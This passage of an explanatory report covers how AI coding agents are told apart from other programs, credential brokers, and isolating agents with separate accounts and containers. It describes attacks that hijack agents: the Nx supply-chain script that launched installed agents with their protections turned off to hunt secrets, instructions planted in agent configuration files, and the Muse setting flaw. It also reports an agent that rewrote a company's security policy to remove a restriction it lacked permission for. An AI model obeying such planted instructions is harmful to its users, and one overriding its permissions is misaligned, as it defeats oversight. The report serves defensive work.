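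Canale and Soulis acknowledge other weaknesses. They corrected their detector after seeing it fail on five of the test cases, so its later success on those cases isn't independent evidence. The bench scans ran seconds after each agent started, which is the best case for the DNS cache. The agents were synthetic, Canale and Soulis built the twins themselves, and everything ran on one machine. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform at a company with thousands of laptops. But the behavioural rules would fail on exact twins on any machine, because that failure follows from the definition of an exact twin.

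Agent Detector recognised the agents even though their keys were invalid and no AI service had accepted a request from them. Any program under the account can connect to an AI service and start a shell, so it needs no secret or permission to look like an agent. This weakness is tolerable for an inventory but matters for authorisation, because a broker that gave agents their own key on this evidence would also give it to any malicious script that imitated them.

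### Whether timing could separate twins

Canale and Soulis tested only rules about process trees and the presence of connections. They accept that a richer detector might do better, because models return text in a characteristic stream and an agent tends to run its next command just after a response ends. They also cite AgentPrint, a study that achieved an F1 score of 0.866 in identifying which agent had produced a sample of encrypted traffic (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). That approach needs equipment on the network path, and it produces a probability without identifying the process or user.

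In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in web browsers, expecting agents to pause while the model works and then act in a burst. Their data included 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a common browser-automation tool, and more than 14,000 sessions of people solving CAPTCHAs. They trained a classifier on 17 features of mouse, keyboard and scrolling activity, then removed features one at a time.

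The classifier did not need any of the four features designed to capture the pauses. It still found every agent with only two features, the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in click duration. It also found all the agents when they replayed recorded human mouse movements. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the classifier was recognising the way Playwright generates clicks and scrolling, not the model's reasoning.

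The result doesn't show whether timing can distinguish agents from other programs on a laptop. The classifier could do without the timing features when it had better clues, but they may still be informative. A command-line agent doesn't move a mouse, so it wouldn't provide those better clues. The study also didn't compare agents with Playwright scripts working without a model, which would presumably produce the same clicks. Instead, the researchers generated the ordinary bot samples from statistical distributions.

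Timing could still help separate real agents from real automation, which are rarely identical. It would be much less useful against a malicious program, which can wait for a network response before running each command.

### What endpoint security products record

Companies often install endpoint security software, which runs with high privileges on each computer and records the programs that start, the files they change and the connections they open. It records each program's parent when the program starts, so the link stays in the log after the parent exits. A check made at the moment of a request can miss a parent that has already exited.

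In most default logs, an agent's actions look the same as the user's. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that analysts can't tell whether an agent or the user opened the user's browser until they follow the process tree. The tree shows whether the browser started from the desktop or from an agent's app. According to MSSP Alert, CrowdStrike's sensors have detected more than 1,800 different AI applications on its customers' computers.

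Microsoft Defender for Endpoint builds an inventory of agents, with one entry for each combination of user, device and agent type. Claude Code running in 15 project folders for one person is therefore a single entry. Defender recognises an agent by detecting its running process, according to Microsoft documentation that Canale and Soulis quote. Microsoft's instructions for administrators say that each entry includes the agent's version, related process and MCP servers, and whether it automatically approves its own actions.

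Microsoft says Defender looks for more than 20 specific agent products on Windows and macOS, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A home-made Python agent is not on the list. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* argues that any fixed list is bound to miss some agents, and advertises a language-model classifier that picks out agents from a company's software inventory. The classifier could recognise a new product sooner, but a script with no installer may never enter the inventory.

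Elastic, which also makes endpoint security software, has published a case that shows how much investigators can learn from a process's ancestry. On 23 July 2026, its software recorded programs on a developer's Mac logging in to a web application at a temporary public address and reading figures from it, including spending. The programs then opened a tunnel that made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet. They also installed LaunchAgents, which are macOS settings files, unrelated to AI agents, that make the system start a program automatically. These kept the tunnel running after the session ended.

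A shell had started most of these programs, so their immediate parent revealed little. Elastic followed the process tree further up and found Claude Code. One of Elastic's detection rules, which looks for AI tools that install something designed to keep running, had raised an alert. Once the LaunchAgents were in place, the system started the programs they controlled, so a check like NoxKey's would find no agent above them. Elastic's log still contained the installation.

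Even so, Elastic could not tell whether the developer was using an agent to publish a private dashboard and test it from outside, or an intruder was using the same agent to keep access to the laptop. The recorded processes, tunnels and logins fit both explanations. Elastic advises analysts to write down both when the evidence supports both.

Two smaller events on the same Mac were just as ambiguous. An ordinary file command had changed the notes that Claude Code keeps about a project. The agent may have been updating its own memory, but any program can run that command. Claude Code's process tree also included a command that read its login token from the Keychain, which Elastic notes is documented behaviour. Silverfort's test theft worked the same way, so a defender can't tell from the command alone whether a thief ran it.

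### The user's instruction and the agent's decision

If an agent exposes a laptop to the internet, the employer may want to know whether the user requested it or the agent chose to do it. The process tree is the same in both cases. On the Mac that Elastic studied, Claude Code was running in a mode that requires fewer approvals, so there may have been no click to show that the developer had agreed to a particular step.

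Zaitsev accepts this limit. "Observing actual kinetic actions is a structured, solvable problem," he told VentureBeat. "Intent is not." The same article describes an incident that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had disclosed. An AI agent belonging to the chief executive of a very large company lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. The agent passed every identity check, and the company discovered the change by accident.

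An investigator needs the conversation between the client and the model to separate the instruction from the decision. Two research systems for Linux collect it. *AgentSight* (2025) intercepts an agent's encrypted traffic at the points where the text is readable and compares it with the system calls (requests to the kernel) that the agent's processes make. *AgentLoupe* (2026) numbers each new prompt and passes the number on to the processes, files and connections that follow from the prompt. An investigator could then trace a suspicious file back to the prompt that led to it.

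Defender's runtime protection instead uses hooks, which are points where an agent's client lets another program inspect what it is about to do. The protection is meant to stop malicious instructions before the agent acts on them. Hooks give Defender information that the operating system doesn't have, but only if the agent's maker provides them. Microsoft lists two supported agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent.

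An investigator who has the conversation can often see whether the user asked for a tunnel or only for a way to check the dashboard from a phone. In the second case, the agent chose to use a tunnel, and whether the user authorised it is a matter of judgement. The conversation doesn't prove who typed the prompt, because a malicious program can start an agent and give it one. Collecting all this text also intrudes on employees' privacy, since it may contain private or confidential material. For that reason, Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector not to read it.

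### How ancestry classifies the five callers

Suppose the broker from the earlier examples adopts NoxKey's rule. It gives the developer's strong cloud key to callers it considers human and a weaker key to agents. An endpoint security product also records the full process tree.

| Caller | Broker's classification | What the recorded tree adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person at a terminal | Human, unless the terminal is inside a listed AI editor | The terminal program the person used |
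| Signed agent | Agent, if its name is on the list | The program that started the agent |
| Script the agent started | Agent, while the chain is intact | The link to the agent, even after the agent exits |
| Malicious install script | Human if the person installed the package, agent if the agent did | The package manager that ran the script |
| Malicious script working through the agent | Agent, if its name is on the list | The malicious script, if it started the agent |

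This works better than checking signatures for the first three callers. The broker can give the person and the agent different keys even when both use the cloud provider's tool, and the agent's scripts get the agent's key. An employer whose staff use a few well-known agents, and who mainly wants to prevent accidents, could reasonably rely on this method.

Using the rule to protect the strong key is dangerous because the malicious install script can get that key. If the developer installed the package from Terminal, no agent is in the parent-process chain, so the broker gives the script the strong key, which it would not give the agent. If the agent installed the package, the script gets the weaker key unless it first breaks the chain, in which case the broker treats it as human.

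If the malicious script starts the agent and works through it, the script appears above the agent in the recorded process tree, where an analyst would normally expect a terminal or the desktop. A check of the agent's signature wouldn't reveal this, and NoxKey's walk would miss it because it stops as soon as it finds an agent. A script in that position isn't conclusive evidence of an attack, since developers also write scripts that start agents. If the malicious script instead changes a file that an already running agent will read, the tree looks exactly as it does when the agent is working for the developer.

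## What malicious code in the user's session can still do

Many of the failures so far have a remedy, such as using an audit token instead of a bare process ID. Suppose that someone has applied every such remedy correctly, and that a malicious install script then runs in the developer's session with the developer's ordinary rights. The check still separates the agent from the script if two conditions hold:

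1. The script cannot produce a process that gives the check the same evidence as the agent.
2. The script cannot make the real agent issue the request.

A stricter check can make the agent harder to imitate, but it can't help when the genuine agent is carrying out a malicious script's instructions, because all the evidence of the agent's identity is then true.

### Putting code into an approved process

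A signature covers a program's files, so a check that relies on it assumes that a process started from those files runs only the publisher's code. Debugging interfaces break this assumption by design, because they let one program pause another and read and change its memory. Programs also load shared libraries when they start, and whoever starts a program can often make it load extra ones. Malicious code that gets into the agent's process by either route makes its requests with the agent's signature, path and hash.

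On macOS the main defence is the hardened runtime, which the publisher turns on when signing. It stops other programs from attaching a debugger, unless the publisher has left in an entitlement meant for development builds. The system ignores environment variables that would add libraries, and it loads only libraries signed by Apple or the program's developer team. The program also can't run code from memory it has just written to. Apple generally requires the hardened runtime for notarisation, so most commercial agents on the Mac have it, including Claude Code's native build.

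However, publishers can claim exceptions, and agents often need some. A JavaScript engine compiles code while it runs, so it needs an exception to the memory rule. Node.js loads add-on libraries from many developers, so its builds typically turn off the restriction on whose libraries may load. The signature covers these exceptions, called entitlements, so a careful broker could read them and refuse a program that accepts anyone's libraries. An agent written as a script gets whatever protections the interpreter's builder chose. The hardened runtime also does not protect the scripts and settings that an interpreter normally reads.

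The Linux kernel's basic rule lets a process trace (debug) another process with the same user ID, provided that the target has no extra privileges and hasn't opted out. A security module called Yama can tighten the rule:

| Yama level | Who may trace a process |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any process that the basic rule permits |
| 1 | Only its ancestors, or a process it has named |
| 2 | Only processes with administrative privileges |
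| 3 | Nobody, until the machine restarts |

Ubuntu uses level 1 by default. This stops a malicious script from attaching to an agent the developer has already started, but the script can still start the agent itself and trace it as a child process. Level 2 prevents this too, but developers then have to run their debuggers with administrative privileges.

A native agent can also opt out of tracing with a single call to the kernel, as some programs that hold SSH keys do. But if the script started the agent with an extra library, the library's code runs before the agent makes that call. Linux ignores such libraries only for programs that gain privileges when they start, and agents normally don't. On an ordinary Linux desktop, even a correct check of the executable's path and hash can't exclude a malicious script that starts the agent itself.

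By default, Windows gives users full access to their own processes, which includes writing to a process's memory and starting new threads in it. The kernel blocks such access to what Microsoft calls protected processes, even from an administrator's programs. These processes also load only suitably signed libraries. Microsoft reserves this protection for its own components and certain approved products, mainly anti-malware software, so the maker of a coding agent can't simply turn it on.

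Any Windows program can adopt milder policies, such as blocking libraries that Microsoft hasn't signed or blocking code generation at run time. An agent built on a JavaScript engine would struggle with the second. The policies also limit what the process does to itself, and the user still has full access to it.

The account rule protects a broker that runs under an administrative account from all of these methods. It does not protect the agent, and the broker's decision depends on the agent.

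### Changed files and extensions

A malicious script can change a program's files instead of altering its running process, then wait for the user to start the program. macOS normally asks for permission before one developer's software modifies another developer's app. In July 2026, the researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk published a way around this. According to Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (2026), any program running with the user's rights can replace an app's main executable and start the changed app without a warning. This works only on apps that came from the web and have run at least once, because Gatekeeper must have finished its first check. Mac App Store apps are not affected because root owns their files, whereas the user typically owns an app downloaded from the web.

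The attack needs no password. Privacy Guides' *macOS Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Replace Any App With Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the replacement looks just like the real app. CyberInsider lists Signal, Chrome and Apple's Xcode among the affected apps and says Apple had not replied to the report about two weeks after receiving it.

A broker that verifies the running code against the publisher's requirement should reject a replaced executable, because the attacker still lacks the publisher's private key. The replacement would pass a check based on the path and fool a person looking at the icon. Apple treats at least some attacks of this kind as flaws to be fixed. CyberInsider reports that Haj Bakry and Mysk had earlier found another method, which used the Mac's built-in archive tool to reach other apps' protected data and take over third-party apps, and that Apple closed it in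 macOS 26.4.

Thieves already change files inside legitimate apps. Help Net Security's *New macOS infostealer impersonates Apple, Microsoft, and Google* (2026) describes Reaper, malware that looks for five cryptocurrency wallet apps. When it finds one, it closes the app and replaces a single file inside it. That file is an archive of the app's JavaScript code, in a format used by Electron, a framework for building desktop apps with web technology. The signed executable can stay unchanged, so a check that covers only the executable would pass. Several desktop agents also use Electron. Electron can check the archive's integrity, but developers have to turn that check on.

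Some programs let other people add code through extensions. Elastic Security Labs' *Phantom in the vault* describes an attack through Obsidian, a note-taking app. The attackers posed as a venture capital firm, gave their targets access to a shared set of notes and told them to turn on plugin synchronisation. When Elastic saw Obsidian start a suspicious command, its analysts first suspected a fake copy of the program. They found that the signature and hash were genuine, no foreign library was involved and the installation was clean. The command came from a plugin whose advertised purpose is to run shell commands. Obsidian was working as its maker intended, so a check on the process would find nothing wrong.

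An agent packaged as an editor extension is even less protected. VS Code usually runs the user's extensions in one process, so a broker cannot distinguish one extension's requests from another's.

### How the Nx attackers used installed agents

A malicious script that can't imitate the agent can still start it. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build system for JavaScript projects, through the npm package registry. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). isotope13's *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attackers obtained the project's publishing token by exploiting a flaw in its automated build process. Kurmi (2025) dates the first malicious version to about 22:32 UTC and says the versions stayed available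 for just over five hours.

The attack on each computer went as follows:

1. A developer, or an automated process, installed Nx, and npm ran the package's install script under that user's account.
2. The script searched for SSH keys, npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and secrets in environment variables.
3. It also looked for three command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q.
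4. If it found one, it started the agent with written instructions to look for sensitive files. It also used the agents' own options to turn off their built-in protections, as JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) describes.
5. It uploaded what it had collected to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

GitHub began disabling the repositories at 09:00 UTC the next day, according to CyberInsider, so for some hours anyone could copy the stolen data.

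Estimates of the damage vary, partly because they count different things. lf32's *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a post on a personal blog, gives 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts, 7,200 exposed repositories and 2,349 stolen credentials. hackernoobtips, another secondary account, gives more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files. These figures are rough, and none measures what the agents contributed. They don't support the claim in the subtitle of lf32's post that all 2,180 developers were hacked by their own AI assistants. The script did much of its searching without any agent, some victims presumably had no agent installed, and an agent's model may have refused the request. Refusals help, but a broker can't rely on them because they depend on the model and on how the attacker words the request.

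Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the method to "living off the land", which means attacking a computer with the trusted tools already installed on it. The agents made the script's search more flexible, since it could describe what it wanted instead of listing file names. They gave it little or no extra access, because it already had the same account rights.

The same method would be more valuable to an attacker on a laptop with better protection. If a broker holds the developer's cloud key and admits only the signed agent, the script can't read the key, but it can start the signed agent and tell it to ask the broker. The request would pass the broker's checks because it comes from an unaltered process with the right publisher. The agent's own approval prompts might not stop the attack either, because whoever starts an agent normally chooses how much it may do without asking. If the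 agent supports centrally managed settings, a company can use them to remove that choice.

### Instructions left in configuration files

A malicious script can change how a coding agent behaves without starting the agent itself. The agent usually loads instruction files from the project and home folders, along with settings that list its MCP servers, the commands to run at certain points in its work and the actions it may take without approval. Developers need to edit these files, so any program running under their account can edit them too. The script can change one, delete itself and exit. The next time the developer starts the agent from a terminal, the agent treats the change as though the developer had made it.

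The effect depends on which file the script changes. Added instructions reach the model as text, which it may or may not follow. Adding an MCP server or command is more reliable for the attacker, because the client starts it regardless of the model's output. Extending the list of permitted actions removes approval prompts that might have alerted the developer. If the script changes the address of the model service, the attacker's server receives the conversation and sends back the tool requests that the client carries out. The attacker has then in effect replaced the model, even though the signed program on the laptop is still the genuine client.

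Some clients ask the developer before using settings that came with a project. This protects a developer who downloads someone else's code. It helps much less against a script already running on the laptop, because the client generally records the developer's answer in a file that the script can change.

Administrators can put some settings in a folder that ordinary users can't write to. Claude Code, for example, gives these settings priority over the user's own, so an employer can use them to forbid modes that skip approval or to lock the list of MCP servers. But project instructions have to stay writable, because developers update them constantly and often have the agent do it.

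### How a hidden setting exposed Meta's Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Muse can send emails, fill in forms and make purchases. The Mac version, released on 17 September, can also read local files, messages and the calendar with the user's permission. On 21 September, Patrick Wardle, a Mac security specialist who founded the Objective-See Foundation, disclosed a flaw in the Mac version that let an attacker take control of Muse through a single setting.

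Muse sent spoken commands to Meta's servers for transcription, and an undocumented setting determined which server received them. NTV's *Meta’nın yapay zeka asistanında kritik açık* (2026) explains that any program running under the user's account could change that setting without asking macOS for permission. When the user next dictated a command, Muse sent the attacker's server the recording and the authentication token that controls the user's Muse account, so the attacker could then direct the agent. Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor* adds that the flaw also allowed prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads.

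Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a big hit* says that Wardle's demonstrations took photos and wrote files using permissions the owner had already granted. The attacker therefore did not have to obtain Muse's permissions separately. NTV points out that macOS could treat these actions as the trusted app's own. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes another demonstration, in which Wardle used a compromised Muse session to get the location of a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

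Meta removed the setting from the released app within a day. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs called the flaw a local privilege escalation rather than a remote exploit, because malicious code had to be running on the Mac already. Wardle confirmed that the fix worked, but noted that attackers can get such code running by persuading someone to paste a command into a terminal, a common trick known as ClickFix.

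Meta was right about what the attacker needed. But "privilege escalation" means the attacker gained something, and the gain here was substantial. TCC normally keeps one app's camera permission from the user's other programs, and the Muse flaw let malicious code use it. The phone was a separate device on which the code had no rights. The defence that same-user code could have done the damage anyway is more persuasive for a token in an ordinary file than for this flaw.

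The incident also shows the limits of hiding credentials from an agent. Meta's cloud service keeps the credentials for a user's connected accounts in a store that the agent can't read. A separate process called Sentinel approves the agent's actions and attaches the real credential as a request leaves. Columbus notes that Wardle's attack did not defeat these protections, which keep an attacker from copying the credentials. But if someone directs the agent with a stolen Muse token, Sentinel has to approve or reject each action without a signal that the owner didn't ask for it.

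Punto Informatico reports that Wardle saw two design errors: the accessible setting and the decision to transcribe speech in the cloud when recent Macs can do it locally. He considered the second more serious. Transcribing on the Mac would have prevented this leak, but it wouldn't have protected any other setting that malicious code can change, so the maker of an agent still has to review each one.

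### Why a correct identification is not enough

The computer scientist Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in 1988, with an example from a commercial computer service. The service's compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, but it had no record of whose authority the compiler was using for that write.

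An agent with a cloud key is in the compiler's position. A request to the broker involves a program, an action and whoever wanted the action done, and the broker's check covers only some of these:

decision = f(program, action)

If the developer and a malicious script each cause the same signed agent to request the same action, the broker receives identical inputs and makes the same decision. A more reliable signature check is better evidence of which agent made the request, but it doesn't show who or what instructed the agent.

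Hardy's remedy was to make a program present a specific right with each request, supplied by the user it was acting for. The compiler's user would have passed it the right to write to one output file, but had no right to the billing file and so couldn't have passed one on. Similarly, a developer could give an agent a credential for one task, such as reading the logs of one server, and a malicious script that took control of the agent during that task could read only those logs. But people use agents because they don't want to specify every step in advance. A task such as "fix the failing deployment" may need broad rights, and the developer may not know which ones until the agent has investigated the failure.

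The agent's client could instead report the source of each instruction to the broker, separating what the user typed from what the client read in a file. This helps against hostile text in a web page, but less against malicious code in the session, which can start the client and supply the text that would normally come from the keyboard.

### What a touch or a fingerprint proves

Because software can imitate keyboard input, some systems ask for evidence that a person acted, called user presence. Security keys are the clearest example. A service sends the key a random challenge, and the key waits for a touch before signing it with a private key that never leaves the device. A malicious script can send the key a request but can't supply the touch. The signed reply records the touch and, because anybody could have touched the key, also records whether the key verified the person with a PIN or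 a fingerprint.

An on-screen button offers much less protection, because it shows only that the window received a click, and software can generate clicks. On Windows, a program can normally send clicks to the user's other ordinary programs. macOS requires a permission for this, but users often grant it to automation tools, including agents that operate the screen. By default, Windows shows its administrator prompts on a separate desktop that the user's programs can't reach. An ordinary app's approval window doesn't have that protection.

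Another reason typed passwords fail is that malicious code can prompt the user for them too. iTnews' *Apple-notarised CrashStealer malware poses as macOS crash-reporting app* describes malware that shows a fake macOS password prompt. The malware checks what the user types against the real account, prompts again if the password is wrong, and uses the correct password to unlock the login Keychain. It can then answer any prompt that requires only that password.

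The strength of a fingerprint as evidence depends on how the app uses it. Some apps have the operating system check the fingerprint and continue if it reports a match. An attacker who can alter the app can make it skip this check. A stronger design keeps a key in the computer's security chip, which allows the key to be used only after the sensor has matched an enrolled finger.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Can malicious code in the session supply it? |
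|---|---|---|
| Click on an ordinary approval window | The window received a click | Often |
| Login password | Whoever answered knows the password | Yes, after capturing it once |
| Fingerprint result that an app acts on | The app accepted a match | Yes, if it can alter the app |
| Touch on a security key | Someone touched the key while it was waiting | No, but it can supply the request |
| Fingerprint that unlocks a key in hardware | An enrolled finger was on the sensor | No, but it can supply the request |

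Even in the last two rows, the evidence shows only that someone responded, not what they thought they were approving. Most security keys have no screen, so the user relies on the computer to show why the key's light is blinking. A malicious script can wait until the user expects to approve something and then submit its own request.

Showing the action on a second device is an improvement. The developer's phone might display "delete the test database", and the phone would sign exactly that description after a fingerprint match:

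approval = signature over (action, target, time)

The cloud provider would carry out the action only if it matched the signed description, so a script on the laptop couldn't change the action after the approval or reuse the approval for something else. This works best for a few serious actions that can each be described in a sentence. It works badly for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands in an afternoon. If the action is "run this script", the person also can't judge it without reading the script.

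People also approve things they have misunderstood. On 23 April 2026, the security company Field Effect dealt with an infostealer called AMOS that had run through Claude Code in the Cursor editor. Attackers had tricked the user into having the agent download and run the malware. SecuriTricks' *AMOS Stealer delivered via Cursor AI agent session* (2026) says that the stolen data left the computer within two minutes. A fingerprint check would not have stopped the attack, because it would have confirmed that a person was present and had instructed the genuine agent.

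Reaper, the malware that alters wallets, depends on a similar mistake. It opens Apple's Script Editor with a script already loaded, in which filler text pushes the harmful command below the visible part of the window. The user then clicks Run themselves, without having seen that command.

### How far the best checks separate the five callers

Suppose the broker runs under an administrative account, checks signatures correctly and holds both of the developer's cloud keys. It gives the weaker key to the signed agent and the stronger one to the cloud provider's tool, which the person at the terminal uses to request it.

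As with the earlier broker, the agent and both scripts can get the strong key by starting that tool. Requiring a touch on a security key for every use makes this much harder because software can't provide the touch, but the person still has to notice when a request isn't theirs.

On a Mac, a malicious script can't easily imitate the agent to get the weaker key directly if the agent is native, uses the hardened runtime, and accepts only its own publisher's libraries. Without a new flaw in macOS, such an agent is hard to imitate. On an ordinary Linux or Windows desktop, the script can inject its code into a genuine copy of the agent. The broker refuses the script that the agent wrote when it runs under Node.js. If that script stays within the rules, it fares worse than the malicious one, which goes on to find a way around the refusal.

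When the malicious script works through the agent, the check on the program doesn't stop it on any of the three systems, and the broker releases the weaker key. Requiring a touch for each use would slow the script down, and might expose it if the developer wasn't expecting a request. It wouldn't reliably separate the script's requests from the developer's, because the agent makes similar requests for the developer all day.

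A developer should assume that any program in the session can use whatever the agent can use without asking. That is a reason to limit what the agent's key can do and how long it lasts, even when the check that guards it is very good. Preventing other programs from using the agent's access would require putting the agent and its files where those programs can't reach them, such as in a separate account or a container.

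## Separate accounts, sessions and containers for agents

Developers can also run the agent under a separate account, so that file permissions apply to it as they would to another person using the machine. Sandboxes and containers instead restrict the agent's processes, and some do so while the agent stays under the developer's account.

### What a second account changes

Suppose a developer on Linux has user ID 1000 and creates an account with ID 1001 for an agent. The developer's cloud key is in a file that only ID 1000 can read. The agent could read the file when it ran under the developer's account, but the same file permissions block it when it runs as ID 1001.

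Programs that the agent starts will normally inherit ID 1001, including the shells and scripts that the agent's code signature doesn't cover. A server that the agent leaves running keeps the ID after the agent exits. If the agent installs a package with a malicious install script, that script runs as 1001 and can't read the developer's key.

Separate accounts also make the simplest peer check, comparing user IDs, useful. A credential broker that checked only user IDs previously gave all five callers the same access. Now it can give ID 1001 a weaker key without verifying a signature or looking up the process, so reused process IDs are no longer a problem.

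Logging improves for the same reason. With a separate account for the agent, a Windows administrator can log only the agent's file accesses by naming that account in the audit entry. Linux's audit system also records a login ID that stays the same when a signed-in person starts a program under another account, so one log entry can show both the agent's account and the person who started the agent.

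The kernel also stops ordinary programs under ID 1000 from attaching a debugger to the agent or changing settings in the agent's home folder. So a second account blocks several ways malicious code in the developer's session could otherwise imitate or alter the agent.

This separation limits only what the agent does directly. If the agent asks a more privileged service to open a file, the kernel checks the service's account, not the agent's. Docker, a popular container system, is the usual example. On a standard Linux installation, an account that can control Docker can use it to get root access, so a developer who lets the agent's account run containers this way exposes the whole system, including the files the separation was meant to protect.

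### Files that a second account can still read

A new account can read any files that their owners have left open to other users, and on a Mac that may be a lot. macOS puts ordinary local users in a shared group called staff, which can typically read its members' home folders. Other users can't read the standard folders inside, such as Documents and Desktop, but they can usually read a folder that the developer creates alongside those folders.

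A settings file in a project folder at the top of the developer's home folder may contain a database password. With the usual defaults, other users can read the file, so the agent can read the password even from a separate account. To prevent this, the developer has to close the project folder, or the whole home folder, to other accounts.

Linux distributions differ in whether they let other users read a home folder. Recent versions of Ubuntu close new home folders to other users and give each user a private group, while older installations often leave home folders readable. Command-line tools for cloud services usually restrict access to their own key files on both systems, so the files most at risk are those people create themselves.

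If the agent runs under the second account but in the developer's terminal window, the two accounts share that terminal. Linux long allowed a program to insert characters into its terminal's input, where the developer's shell would read them as typed commands. Newer kernels can turn this off. Starting the agent in its own terminal also avoids the problem.

### Microsoft's agent accounts and workspace

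Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) makes separate accounts the first of four principles for agents. The others are limited privileges that the user can revoke, a signature from a trusted source, and privacy protection. Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that operates apps by clicking and typing, was the first to use the design.

Copilot Actions runs under a standard account, without administrator rights, in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace. In the preview, the workspace was a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so the agent could work in an app while the person used the computer for something else. Microsoft wrote that the workspace relies on security boundaries that the company will defend under its servicing criteria.

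An agent with its own account can do little with the user's documents until someone shares them. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the workspace can give the agent read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Later preview builds require consent, and the user can choose for each agent whether to allow access always, never or only after a prompt. The choice covers all six folders together, so a user who lets an agent sort holiday photos also gives it access to any tax returns in Documents.

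The agent can't normally read the hidden folder where a cloud tool keeps its key, because it isn't one of the six folders. The macOS privacy system does the reverse, guarding Documents but typically not that folder. The agent's account can also open any folder available to all signed-in users and use any app installed for everyone.

Microsoft has extended the design to MCP servers. By default, servers that an agent finds through Windows' own registry of MCP servers run in an agent session, under an agent account. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, they cannot directly access the user's credentials, settings or open windows, or the user's files unless the user agrees. They can still connect to the internet.

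Two details weaken this. The user grants file access to the host, which is the app they are using, and every server the host uses shares that access. If one of a host's five servers needs the Documents folder, all five can read it. The preview also requires servers to be native programs in Windows app packages, which excludes the scripts and simpler bundles that many developers use to distribute MCP servers. A setting for testing lets servers in those formats run with fewer protections.

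### Microsoft Execution Containers

The agent workspace suits an agent that operates desktop apps, but a coding agent needs to start hundreds of short commands quickly, and giving each command its own desktop would be wasteful. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which offers several kinds of isolation through one set of rules. Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October 2026.

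MXC is a library that developers build into their software. The developer writes a policy listing the folders, network destinations and parts of the desktop that a task may use, and MXC translates it into restrictions that the operating system can enforce. According to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement as reposted on a Windows forum, the contained program doesn't control the policy, so it can't give itself more access.

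Developers can run the whole agent in a container or only parts of it, such as its tools and the code the model writes. If only the commands run in the container, the client can keep its login token where they can't read it. But the client still has the developer's full rights, and the container's policy doesn't cover changes made by the client's editing tool. OpenAI's sandbox for Codex on Windows uses a similar split.

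**Process containers** are the lightest kind. Antipov (2026), in *Microsoft посадила ИИ на короткий поводок. Windows получила цифровые клетки*, lists the mechanism on each system: AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. With AppContainer, a program keeps its user's identity and gets a second one for the container, and Windows normally requires both to have permission:

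access = permitted for the user's account AND permitted for the container

Seatbelt checks a process's requests against a set of rules. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, without the excluded folders. Child processes inherit these restrictions.

A program in a container still runs under the user's account, so logs that identify programs by account show the user's name, and the user's other programs can access the container. A Windows service could read the container's identity from the program's token, but any program can generally create a container and choose the name from which that identity is derived. The identity is therefore better evidence that a program is restricted than of which program it is.

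**Session containers** exist only on Windows 11 and resemble the agent workspace. The agent gets its own account and session, which separate its desktop, clipboard and input devices from the person's. Microsoft says this prevents an agent from faking windows on the person's screen or typing into their apps. In June, Microsoft planned to start with sessions that had no interactive desktop, but Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes a separate graphical environment at general availability. The agent and the person still share one Windows kernel, so a kernel flaw could let the agent escape the container.

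**Linux containers** run on Windows through WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Microsoft (2026) released them as a public preview in June and planned general availability for the fall. WSL runs Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Despite this separation, ordinary WSL lets Linux programs open the user's Windows files and start Windows programs. A container in WSL protects the user only to the extent that it blocks this access.

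**Micro-VMs** are small virtual machines that start quickly. An agent that breaks out of its own kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Microsoft cited research on language models escaping sandboxes as a reason for offering micro-VMs, which were still experimental in October.

Microsoft also rents out whole cloud PCs for agents through Windows 365 for Agents, so an agent doesn't share a physical machine with its user. According to Microsoft's documentation, each agent's tokens are valid only for its cloud PC, which Microsoft resets before anyone uses it again.

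### Whether Microsoft defends the containers

Microsoft has made more cautious claims about MXC than about the agent workspace. During the preview, Microsoft told developers in a notice on its code repository not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, and admitted that some policies were "overly permissive". At that stage, MXC on Windows could not yet enforce a list of forbidden folders or restrict connections by host.

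*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of personal notes on the project, records that Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October 2026, the day before the stable release. According to the notes, forbidden folders now work on Windows, but no mechanism changed when Microsoft removed the warning. The writer still recommends MXC as a guard against accidents rather than against a determined attacker. Removing the warning does not commit Microsoft to fixing every escape, and its October announcement is also measured, describing the containment as "designed to prevent" forbidden operations.

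| Container | What is separate | What the agent and user share | Status of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
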